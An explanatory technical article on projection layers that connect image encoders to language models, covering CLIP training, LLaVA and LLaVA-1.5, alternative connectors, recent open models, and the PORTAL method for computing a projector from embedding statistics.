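# Projection layers between specialist encoders and language models: why they work for images and less well for audio, tables and other data

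## Encoders, language models and the layer that joins them

A projection layer, or projector, is a small trained component that lets a language model take in data other than text. A separate network, the encoder, first turns a picture, recording or table into a list of vectors (ordered lists of numbers). The projector converts these into vectors of the kind the language model computes with, and the language model processes them together with the words of a question. The method became standard for images in 2023 with LLaVA, which joins an image encoder to a language model. Researchers have since tried it on other modalities, or kinds of data, including speech, time series, sensor readings and molecules. They often call fitting one model's vectors to another's "alignment", a sense of the word unrelated to human values.

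The appeal of a projection layer is mostly economic. Good encoders and language models already exist and were expensive to train, so only the layer that joins them has to be new.

### How a language model receives text

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, in a table. The lookup ignores context, so "bank" gets the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank loan". A transformer, a deep stack of layers in which each position can use information from the positions before it, then processes the whole sequence and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the model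 picks a token, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation.

The model uses the table only to turn text into vectors. From the first layer on, it does arithmetic on vectors of a fixed width (4,096 numbers each in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights), and the arithmetic is the same whether or not a vector came from the table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) used this in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They put a few free vectors, called a "soft prompt", in front of the embedded text and trained only those vectors, leaving the language model unchanged. For their largest model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. At that size, soft prompts matched ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on a suite of eight language tasks, and even a single vector gave strong results. The trained vectors had no readable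 meaning, apart from traces of the words some of them had started from.

A language model can process any vector of the right width, but the output may not be sensible. Some procedure has to find vectors that produce sensible output, and it has to find different ones for each picture.

### What an encoder outputs

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual procedure for images. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by a matrix to get one vector per patch. A transformer then mixes information between the patches, so that each final vector describes its patch in the context of the whole picture. An encoder with 14-pixel patches divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches. One extra summary vector brings the output to 257 vectors, each containing 1,024 numbers in a commonly used version.

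The encoder's training determines what those vectors contain. The most widely used image encoders come from CLIP, a training method published by OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, both from scratch, on 400 million internet images and their accompanying texts. Data that matches inputs of another modality, such as images, with texts about them is called paired data.

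At first they had the network predict the words of each caption. They then switched to an easier task, picking out which caption belongs to which image, and found it about four times as efficient. Take a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions. Each encoder outputs one vector per item, and training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way) while lowering it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

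$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption $i$. The temperature $\tau$, which is learned, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions at each step.

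An image's vector therefore has to contain whatever distinguishes its caption from about thirty thousand others. The encoder can leave out anything that captions rarely mention with little increase in the loss. An encoder trained to match its inputs with text is called a text-supervised encoder. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 125 multimodal models, states that the features from such encoders are already aligned with language concepts, which makes them easier for a language model to use. But CLIP's image vectors are aligned with CLIP's own text encoder, which the builders of these models discard. The language model that replaces it was trained separately and has its own vector space, so some conversion is still necessary.

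### The projector and its training

The simplest projector is a single matrix $W$. If $Z$ holds the encoder's vectors, then $H = WZ$ holds the projected tokens, which go into the language model's input beside the token embeddings. A matrix that maps vectors of width 1,024 to width 4,096 has about 4.2 million weights, less than a thousandth of the number in GPT-J. Some systems use a two-layer network instead. Either way, each encoder vector becomes one projected token, so an image of 256 patches takes up 256 positions in the input.

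To train the projector, researchers run a picture through the encoder and the projector, give the result to the language model, and compare the model's next-token predictions with the real caption. Both large networks can stay frozen, meaning that training doesn't change their weights. The error signal still passes backward through the frozen language model to the projector, where it determines how $W$ should change.

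LoRA is a compromise between freezing a model and retraining it. It freezes the original weights, selects some of the weight matrices, and for each one trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 require training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find out what information a network's vectors contain. They freeze the network, then train a linear classifier on its vectors. If the classifier can distinguish hippos from elephants, the vectors contain that difference in an easily accessible form. A language model that receives the same vectors may still not use it.

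Serialisation avoids the encoder by writing structured data out as plain text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, used it to produce training questions about photographs with a text-only version of GPT-4. The prompts contained captions and lines giving the positions of objects, such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]". Serialisation is a much more serious rival to the projector for small tables, which lose very little when written as text, than for photographs, which lose nearly everything.

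### Other ways to connect an encoder

**Learned queries.** In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) placed a small transformer, the Q-Former, between the encoder and the language model. It has 32 trained query vectors, each of which gathers information from the encoder's whole output. The Q-Former turns an input of 257 vectors of width 1,024 into 32 vectors of width 768, which a linear layer then maps to the language model's width. It has 188 million weights and needs two rounds of training, first on images and texts without the language model, partly with a CLIP-like loss, and then through the frozen language model. The short output takes little compute to process, but any information the queries miss never reaches the language model. An and colleagues report that designers of later connectors raised this objection.

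**Cross-attention.** Flamingo, a DeepMind model, feeds the image into new layers inserted between the frozen layers of a language model, rather than into the input sequence (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022). A resampler, similar in idea to the Q-Former, first reduces the image to 64 vectors. In each new layer, every text position computes a query, compares it with keys derived from these vectors and takes in a weighted mix of the corresponding values. The layer's output is multiplied by a gate, $\tanh(\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ starting at zero, so at the start of training the combined model computes exactly what the original language model did. The largest Flamingo adds roughly 10 billion weights to a language model of 70 billion, and its training data included 1.8 billion images with their web descriptions. On VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs, it scored 56.3% without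 worked examples that included images, compared with 65.0% for BLIP-2, which had 54 times fewer trainable weights.

**Discrete tokens.** The last approach turns the image into something like words. The system keeps a codebook, a finite list of learned vectors, and replaces each encoder vector with the number of the nearest entry, which can join the vocabulary as a new token (Li, Fu and colleagues, *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). In Chameleon, an early example, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, according to *MoMa* (2024). The model in *Emu3* (2024) uses 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768. Such a model can also produce images, since it can predict visual tokens as readily as text. But 4,096 tokens from Emu3's codebook hold under 8 kilobytes of information, while the image's raw pixels take up 786 kilobytes. *Reading, Writing,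 Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) identifies this loss of information as a bottleneck. Emu3's transformer was also trained from scratch, and its successor in *Emu3.5* (2025) took over 10 trillion tokens of pre-training, so these models give up the saving that makes projectors attractive.

### From frozen language models to LLaVA

Researchers mapped images into a space of word vectors before large language models existed. *From Visual Attributes to Adjectives through Decompositional Distributional Semantics* (2015) fits such a map and labels an image with the nearest word. From 2021, a language model could continue from the mapped vectors in whole sentences.

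*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes a system called Frozen. The researchers kept a language model of 7 billion weights unchanged and trained an image encoder from scratch by passing the training signal back through it, using about three million captioned images. The encoder turned each image into two vectors, which were placed before the text. Although it had trained only on captions, the system answered 29.5% of VQAv2 questions correctly, and 38.2% after four worked examples in the prompt. These scores somewhat overstate how much it used the images. A control version whose encoder received only blacked-out images reached 26.2% and 33.3%, because many questions have a likely answer that can be guessed without the picture. Fine-tuning the language model as well lowered the scores to 24.0% and 29.2%. Tsimpoukelli and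 colleagues attributed this to the small amount of paired data compared with the text used to train the original model, and the result was an early argument for keeping the language model unchanged.

Frozen still required training a whole encoder. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze an existing image encoder as well and trained only a single linear layer between it and GPT-J. They compared three encoders trained with different amounts of language. CLIP was trained on images with full captions. A ResNet, a convolutional image network, was trained on images with category labels, such as the names of animals. BEIT was trained without language, by filling in hidden parts of images.

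| | Right animal named in caption | VQA accuracy, four examples |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 40.3% |
| ResNet (category labels) | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT (images only) | 13% | 31.7% |
| No image | – | 37.0% |

The language model answered questions worse with BEIT's projected image tokens than with no image. The linear layer still conveyed coarse visual properties, but few of the distinctions needed to choose the right noun. When a caption named the wrong animal, that animal was about as closely related to the right one with BEIT as with CLIP.

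The three encoders also differ in architecture and in the number of vectors they supply, which Merullo and colleagues did not control. Two of their results suggest that these differences don't explain the gap in performance. The ResNet did better than BEIT, although it supplied only 2 vectors per image and BEIT supplied 196. And a BEIT with further training on image classification scored 45.3 on one captioning test, up from 18.9 without that training and slightly above CLIP's 43.9. Category labels were therefore enough supervision, at least for captions. Consistent with this, linear probes showed that BEIT's original vectors generally held less fine-grained category information, and a projector cannot recover information that the encoder has left out.

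By early 2023, researchers had come to favor more complex connectors, such as those in Flamingo and BLIP-2. Liu and colleagues returned to a single matrix for LLaVA. They acknowledged that both of the other designs were more sophisticated, but kept the simple one partly because it let them run experiments on their training data quickly.

LLaVA had advantages before its projector was trained. The internet has hundreds of millions of captioned photographs, CLIP's encoder had already learned from them, and captions name the things people tend to ask about. These advantages are much weaker for heart-rate traces and spreadsheets. What must be true of a modality, its encoder and its paired data for a small projector to be enough?

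## LLaVA: an image encoder joined to a language model

Small projectors have worked best for photographs, and LLaVA is the simplest example. It uses a single matrix to connect CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, a large transformer that takes 14-pixel patches, to Vicuna, an open chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA language models.

### From a picture to an answer

LLaVA uses the encoder's 256 patch vectors for a 224-pixel image and leaves out the extra summary vector. Liu and colleagues took the patch vectors from just before the encoder's last layer. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, this gave 90.9% accuracy, against 90.0% with the last layer's output. They suspected the last layer holds more about the image as a whole and less about its details. That is plausible because CLIP's training loss compares one vector per image with one per caption and does not directly constrain the final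 patch vectors.

The projector then computes $H = WZ$. It multiplies each patch vector separately by the same matrix, so it can't compare two patches or count anything. If a question depends on where two objects are relative to each other, either the encoder has already recorded that relation in its vectors or the language model has to work it out from the projected tokens.

The projected tokens go into an ordinary chat transcript. A system message comes first, then the user's turn with the question and the image, then the assistant's answer. During training, the image is placed randomly before or after the first question. Later questions are text only, but the model can still use the image because each position has access to all earlier ones.

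The training loss is the usual one for language models, restricted to the answers:

$$L = -\sum_{i \in A} \log p(x_i \mid H, x_{<i})$$

Here $A$ is the set of positions in the assistant's answers, including the marker that ends each answer, and $x_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$. The loss excludes the questions, which are part of the input, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. The loss also excludes the projected tokens, because they don't correspond to entries in the vocabulary and so there is no correct word to predict.

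### Two training stages

In the alignment stage, Liu and colleagues froze the encoder and the language model and trained only $W$. They filtered a public collection of captioned web images down to 595,000 pairs and turned each pair into a short conversation, with a request for a brief description, picked at random from a list, followed by the original caption as the answer. One pass through the data in batches of 128 takes about 4,650 updates. Liu and colleagues compared the result to an image tokenizer fitted to the frozen language model.

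In the instruction-tuning stage, Liu and colleagues kept the encoder frozen and trained the language model together with the projector. They made three passes over 158,000 examples, at one hundredth of the earlier learning rate. LLaVA's results therefore come from both the projection matrix and the billions of language model weights adjusted to work with projected tokens. The alignment stage did help, since accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 90.9% to 85.8% when they skipped it and trained directly on that dataset.

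### How a text-only GPT-4 wrote the image data

In early 2023 conversations about images were scarce, though captioned images were plentiful. Liu and colleagues used the text-only GPT-4 to write such conversations, giving it each image's captions and object positions as text. The images came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes for which people had already written captions and drawn boxes around objects. From the list of boxes, GPT-4 could infer that one person stood to the left of another, or how many suitcases there were.

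One of the photographs shows people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. From the captions and boxes, GPT-4 wrote a question about the type of vehicle, a paragraph describing the scene, and a reasoning question about what challenge the people faced (fitting everything into the car). The full set has 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. People wrote only a handful of sample dialogues for each type, which served as examples in the prompts. The instructions for conversations allowed only questions with definite answers. ChatGPT was cheaper but produced worse data, for instance on spatial reasoning.

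One weakness of the method is that GPT-4 had no information about details the captions left out, such as the color of a jacket. If it supplied such a detail anyway, any mistake went into the training data. The method also depends on descriptions as detailed as COCO's, which have several sentences for each photograph and labeled positions for the objects.

### The first results

The paper's best-known result is that LLaVA reached 85.1% of GPT-4's score on visual chat. The test had 90 questions about 30 COCO photographs, and the questions were generated in the same way as the training data. LLaVA received the photographs, while GPT-4 received the captions and bounding boxes. A second copy of GPT-4, also limited to text, rated both sets of answers from 1 to 10. The figure therefore compares LLaVA with a language model that had read a good description of each picture, according to a judge that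 had read the same description. The judge could not reliably credit LLaVA for correct details that the description left out.

Comparing versions of LLaVA on this test is more informative. Without the instruction-tuning stage, the score was 21.5%. Training on the conversations alone raised it to 73.8%, and adding descriptions and reasoning questions raised it to 85.1%. The extra data also improved the score on conversational questions, from 76.5% to 83.1%.

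A harder test used 24 varied images, including memes and sketches, with 60 questions. LLaVA scored 67.3% overall, and BLIP-2 scored 38.1%. But LLaVA scored 81.7% on complex reasoning and only 52.5% on detailed description, probably because the reasoning questions rely more on what Vicuna already knew and less on what is in the picture. One image showed a refrigerator with yogurt and strawberries. When asked whether there was strawberry-flavored yogurt, LLaVA wrongly answered yes. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that LLaVA sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", recognizing the objects but not how they relate to each other.

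LLaVA's score of 90.9% on ScienceQA was slightly below the best published result of 91.7% and above the human score of 88.4%. Text-only GPT-4 scored 82.7%. Having GPT-4 reconsider both answers whenever it disagreed with LLaVA raised the overall score to 92.5%, a record at the time. Accuracy rose even on questions that came with an image, because some of them can be answered without looking at it. The 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA scored 89.8%, only 1.1 points below the 13-billion version.

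### What LLaVA-1.5 changed

LLaVA was good at conversation but bad at the short answers that most benchmarks require. It also tended to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, since its training data had few of them. InstructBLIP, a rival built on the Q-Former, had the opposite problem. When asked to explain in detail whether a scene was unusual, it replied with one word. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this while keeping the design simple, and called the result LLaVA-1.5.

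They replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, moved to a version of CLIP's encoder that takes 336-pixel images, and added standard question-answering datasets to the training data. Where a dataset had short answers, they appended an instruction asking for a single word or phrase, so the prompt showed which kind of answer was wanted. They made the changes one after another and measured the effect on three tests: GQA (short answers about scenes), MME (yes-or-no questions about what is visible) and MM-Vet (open-ended questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers).

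| Change, added to those above | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7 billion weights | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| VQAv2 training questions | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| Instruction on answer format | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| Two-layer projector | 47.3 | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| Questions on outside knowledge and on text in images | 50.0 | 1377.6 | 29.6 |
| Questions about parts of images | 50.3 | 1426.5 | 30.8 |
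| 336-pixel images | 51.4 | 1450 | 30.3 |
| GQA training questions | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |
| Text-only conversations | 62.0 | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| Language model of 13 billion weights | 63.3 | 1531.3 | 36.1 |

The better projector accounts for 31 of the 722 points gained on MME. The first two changes, which affect only the training questions and their wording, account for 514. The exact split would differ if the changes were made in another order, but order alone can't explain so large a gap. Because the language model is also trained, it can adapt to whatever the projector supplies, which probably makes the projector's form matter less. A large gain on one benchmark may also not carry over to others. When the model trained on GQA's own questions, its GQA score rose by 10.6 points, while its MM-Vet score hardly changed.

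The sizes involved are easy to work out for the 7-billion-weight version. An image of 336 by 336 pixels in 14-pixel patches gives $24 \times 24 = 576$ patches, and so 576 vectors of width 1,024. The projector's first layer takes each vector to width 4,096. A smooth nonlinear function, GELU, acts on the result, and the second layer keeps the width at 4,096. Counting the constants that each layer adds, the number of weights is

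$$(1{,}024 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096) + (4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 20{,}979{,}712$$

or about 21 million, 0.3% of the language model's 7 billion. The raw image is 338,688 numbers (three color values per pixel), while the projected tokens are about 2.4 million. The language model thus receives more numbers than the image had to begin with. What goes missing is whatever the encoder didn't record, along with anything too small to survive when a large photograph is shrunk to 336 pixels.

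To deal with the shrinking, Liu and colleagues built a high-resolution variant. It cuts the picture into up to six 224-pixel tiles, encodes each separately, and adds a reduced copy of the whole picture to show how the tiles fit together. A special token at the end of each row of vectors marks the picture's shape. With 13 billion weights, this variant scored 39.4 on MM-Vet, up from 36.1 for the standard version.

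Higher resolution also made the model hallucinate less. Liu and colleagues proposed that if the training answers mention details too small for the encoder to register, the model learns to state details without evidence, including in other answers, even when the training answers are correct.

LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 captioned images for the alignment stage and 665,000 examples for instruction tuning. Training took about 26 hours on eight A100 processors. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test outside its training mix, the version with 7 billion weights scored 64.3, against 54.5 for IDEFICS-80B, an open model similar to Flamingo with over ten times as many weights. Training on a random half of the instruction data preserved over 98% of the performance. *OnceSelect* (Dong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) kept 99.2% with a carefully chosen 15% of the data, compared with 95.7% for a random 15%.

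These figures don't include the training of CLIP's encoder, which Liu and colleagues cited when they questioned whether a long alignment stage was necessary. LLaVA-1.5 shows that about a million examples are enough to connect such an encoder to a good language model.

### Projectors in the open models of 2025 and 2026

Small projectors remain common in leading open models. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Unlike LLaVA's projector, it merges each square of four neighboring patch vectors into one token, which cuts the input to a quarter of its length. *ResVision* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the later Qwen3.8. Each patch is 16 pixels wide, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096.

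Google's Gemma 3 has an even simpler projector, a single linear layer. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors from an 896-pixel image, the model averages them in blocks of sixteen, and the linear layer converts the resulting 256 averages. Averaging discards differences between neighboring patches before the projector can use them, whereas Qwen's method passes all four vectors to the trained network. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, from the Korean company Naver, also uses a linear layer, and its technical report (2026) cites LLaVA as a precedent.

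The projector has grown little since LLaVA-1.5, where it had 21 million weights. *GroundAnything* (2026) connects the image encoder of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, to a small Qwen3 language model through two layers with 27 million weights in total. Most of the increase comes from taking in four patch vectors at once.

Most developers, however, have abandoned LLaVA's low-compute training. Qwen3-VL still begins with an alignment stage that trains only the projector, but this stage alone uses about 67 billion tokens, roughly 200 times as many as LLaVA-1.5's. The Qwen team then trained the encoder, projector and language model on about 2.1 trillion more. They also added projectors that feed features from the middle of the encoder into the language model's first three layers. Naver kept its encoder trainable throughout to improve its handling of Korean material. By contrast, the *Gemma 4 Technical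 Report* (2026) states that Google's image encoders stayed frozen during pre-training, while the language models trained on images along with text. One of the five Gemma 4 sizes has no image encoder.

Developers still prefer text-supervised encoders, even when this much training follows. For STEP3-VL-10B, the Chinese company StepFun compared a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, which learned from images without text. DINOv3 is excellent at purely visual tasks, but the combined model learned slowly with it, and the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) concludes that efficient training still requires a language-aligned encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how they perform inside multimodal models, and versions of the text-supervised SigLIP 2 take the first nine places. That agrees with what Merullo and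 colleagues found in 2022.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested the original, fully frozen recipe with a modern language model in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They connected GLM-5.2, a text-only model of 743 billion weights, to the frozen encoder of Kimi K2.6. They trained only a projector of 50 million weights, first on 131,072 conversations about images and then by reinforcement learning on math problems that the model could read only from a picture. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8%, compared with 42.3% when the images were removed, a difference of 14.5 points.

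The gains varied widely by task. On BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, images added 24 points for questions about spatial relations and 20 for judging which of two points is closer. On tasks that require comparing several images, they added less than 2 points overall, and nearly half of the model's responses never reached a readable answer. The projector had trained only on single images. More training of the projector alone improved some of the weak results. With 1,000 examples of matching points between two images, accuracy on that BLINK task rose from 26% to 56%.

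Lee and colleagues got nearly the same MMMU-Pro score, 56.9%, with a second very large language model, and concluded that the task limits the score, not the language model. The task is unlikely to be the limit, because other models score higher. Their projector for the newer GLM-5.3 reached 62.9%, and Gemma 4, whose language models trained on images from the start, scores 69.1% with 12 billion weights and 76.9% with 31 billion. The test settings differ, so the exact gaps mean little, but a model with a small fraction of GLM-5.2's weights could hardly be so far ahead if the task were the limit. More likely, the scores are limited by what a frozen language model can do with projected tokens, or by what the encoder and projector give it.

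### Where image understanding stands

The best models now almost always answer simple questions about images correctly, but they are less reliable with images than with text. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. In one image question, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

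The questions come in groups of four close variants. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for the top five models fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. An AI model classified the errors, and a second model from a different company put the share for perception at 72%.

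Two features of the test inflate these numbers. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so the error rates are higher than in everyday use. Since 58% of the questions include an image, visual errors would also be common even if models handled images and text equally well. But the nine best models met the stricter standard less often on groups with images (64% to 89%) than on text-only groups (83% to 97%). People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions and made more mistakes in logic and arithmetic.

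Extra reasoning, which fixes many errors on text, does little for vision. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort lowered its score on the stricter standard by 42 points in math and symbol manipulation, but by only 3 points in vision. This would be expected if the needed detail is missing or unclear in the information the model reasons about. Another benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

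These results describe image understanding in general. They can't be attributed to projectors, because the companies have not disclosed the designs of many of the tested models, and some may have no separate encoder or projector. *ResVision* gives more specific evidence from Qwen3.8, whose design is public. In that model, fine spatial detail fades when it falls within the area of a single token, and counting gets worse once there are more objects than tokens to represent them.

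## What training the projector accomplishes

In the alignment stage, the projector might learn what the images mean, such as which patch vectors should have the same effect as the word "dog". Or it might only move the image vectors into a range the language model can work with, and leave the rest to instruction tuning. The difference matters most for modalities with little paired data. If the projector only has to get vectors into the right range, it might need just a few thousand training examples, or even none.

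### Earlier studies disagreed

Skipping the alignment stage lowered the original LLaVA's ScienceQA score by about five points. But *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt LLaVA-1.5 with the same encoder, language model and data, went straight to instruction tuning, and found a statistically significant increase in the combined score on twelve benchmarks (p = 0.006). Training also took 20% to 25% less compute.

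Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Cambrian-1* that the stage does help. They connected 23 image encoders to Vicuna and either skipped the stage or trained the projector on about 0.5 million or 1.2 million captions. Every model then received the same instruction tuning. The benefit depended heavily on the encoder. With the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, the first half million captions raised the average score only from 48.4 to 49.0. With DFN-CLIP ViT-H, a larger encoder trained in a similar way, the same captions raised it from 36.8 to 50.6. With one encoder trained on category labels, the average fell slightly.

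Tong and colleagues also reported that 1.2 million captions were better than half a million. But the larger set was a different collection, so the improvement may come from better captions rather than more of them.

A third study often cited in this debate, *MM1* (McKinzie, Gan and colleagues, 2024), compared three connector designs and found that the choice made little difference. Image resolution and the number of projected tokens mattered much more. The researchers trained the encoder, connector and language model together, so the result doesn't show what training the projector alone accomplishes.

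### Most of the benefit comes from few captions

In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) tried to explain these results by measuring what the alignment stage adds. They first varied the number of captions by training projectors on different shares of LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 caption pairs. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning on 665,000 examples. To save compute, they used MobileLLaMA, a language model with 1.4 billion weights, together with CLIP's encoder and a two-layer projector.

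| Share of caption pairs used | Average of 16 benchmarks | MMBench | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.9 | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 37.1 | 39.3 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 37.7 | 39.0 | 14.2 |
| 50% | 38.6 | 42.2 | 15.4 |
| 100% | 38.2 | 39.9 | 15.7 |

Training on a tenth of the captions (about 56,000 pairs, or roughly 220 updates of the projector's weights) gave 85% of the total gain, and training on a fifth gave 93%. The average stopped improving beyond half of the data. A second collection of 1.2 million captions did no better, with a best average of 38.1.

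The gains differed widely between tasks. MMBench alone accounted for a quarter of the average gain, and almost all of its improvement came with the first tenth of the captions. DocVQA, which asks about the text of scanned documents, made only 62% of its gain with the first tenth, and its score kept rising slightly up to the full set. Reading text seems to require more captions than the other tasks do.

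### Averaging two projectors

The next experiment asked how specific a good projector has to be. Gröger and colleagues trained two projectors for Vicuna from the same random starting weights, one on LLaVA-1.5's captions and one on the collection of 1.2 million. They then blended the weights:

$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,W_{A} + \alpha\,W_{B}$$

After the usual instruction tuning, all three blends tested ($\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) had a better average score than either original projector. The best was $\alpha = 0.5$, where every weight is the average of the two originals. If only a narrow set of weights worked, the blends would probably have fallen outside it.

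Gröger and colleagues trained two projectors on the same captions from different random starts. Each scored about 80 on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a model's captions match reference captions, but an equal blend of the two scored only 0.7.

Averaging the weights of two projectors can fail when they have more than one layer, a familiar problem with neural networks. Suppose one projector uses its first hidden unit for edges and its second for color, while another does the reverse. Both work, but averaging their weights makes each unit respond to a mixture of edges and color, which the second layer can't separate. Two projectors that start with the same weights tend to use the same units for the same purposes, even when their training data differ.

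The two experiments also used different measures. The successful blends were followed by instruction tuning, which could have let the language model compensate for a damaged projector. Gröger and colleagues don't make clear whether they measured the failed blend's caption score before or after that tuning. It was probably before, since in their other experiments even a random projector led to a usable model after instruction tuning. If so, the score of 0.7 is the study's only result for a language model that had not yet adapted to images, and it suggests that such a model is much less tolerant of changes to the projector.

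### PORTAL: a projector without captions

If many projectors work equally well, it may be possible to calculate one. The method that Gröger and colleagues propose, PORTAL, uses two sets of vectors: the patch vectors of 1,024 photographs without captions, and the language model's table of token embeddings. It needs three things from each set:

- the mean
- the principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, in order
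- the spread (standard deviation) along each of these directions

PORTAL then shifts, rotates and rescales the image vectors so that these statistics match those of the token embeddings. It maps the direction in which image vectors vary most to the direction in which token embeddings vary most, then the second to the second, and so on for 512 directions. The projector's first layer becomes

$$W_1 = V_t \,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right) V_s^{\top}, \qquad b_1 = \mu_t - W_1\mu_s$$

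Here $\mu$ is a mean, the columns of $V$ are principal directions and $\sigma$ contains the spreads. The subscript $s$ (source) marks the image vectors and $t$ (target) the token embeddings. The second layer starts as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The whole calculation takes less than 30 seconds on one RTX 3090 graphics card.

A two-dimensional example shows the steps. Suppose the image vectors have mean $(10, 5)$. They vary most along $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a spread of 5, and less along $(-0.8, 0.6)$, with a spread of 1. The token embeddings have mean $(0.1, 0.2)$, a spread of 0.5 along $(0, 1)$ and a spread of 0.2 along $(1, 0)$. The ratios of the spreads are $0.5/5 = 0.1$ and $0.2/1 = 0.2$, so

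$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.16&0.12\\0.06&0.08\end{pmatrix}$$

$$b_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.2\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1.0\\1.0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

A patch with the vector $(14.6, 7.8)$ lies one spread forward from the mean along the main image direction and two spreads backward along the other. Multiplying by $W_1$ gives $(-1.4, 1.5)$, and adding $b_1$ gives $(-0.3, 0.7)$. This point lies one spread forward along the main direction of the token embeddings and two spreads backward along the other. The patch has kept its relative position, but in a cloud of points with a different center, orientation and size.

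The projector then applies the GELU function between its two layers, turning $(-0.3, 0.7)$ into about $(-0.11, 0.53)$. Real token embeddings consist of numbers much closer to zero, where GELU roughly halves its input. This shortens the vectors but hardly changes their directions. Gröger and colleagues argue that direction is what matters, because the language models they used normalize vectors before computing attention.

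### Does the projector need to imitate token embeddings?

By this reasoning, image vectors should be easier for a language model to process if they point in as many different directions as token embeddings do. Gröger and colleagues measured this with the effective dimension:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

The effective dimension equals the number of directions if the spread is the same in all of them, and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. In the example above, the image vectors have an effective dimension of $(25+1)^2/(625+1) \approx 1.08$. It is 4.5 for CLIP's patch vectors and about 1,430 for Vicuna's token embeddings. For PORTAL's output for Vicuna it is 267, close to the 320 for token embeddings restricted to the 512 directions that PORTAL matches.

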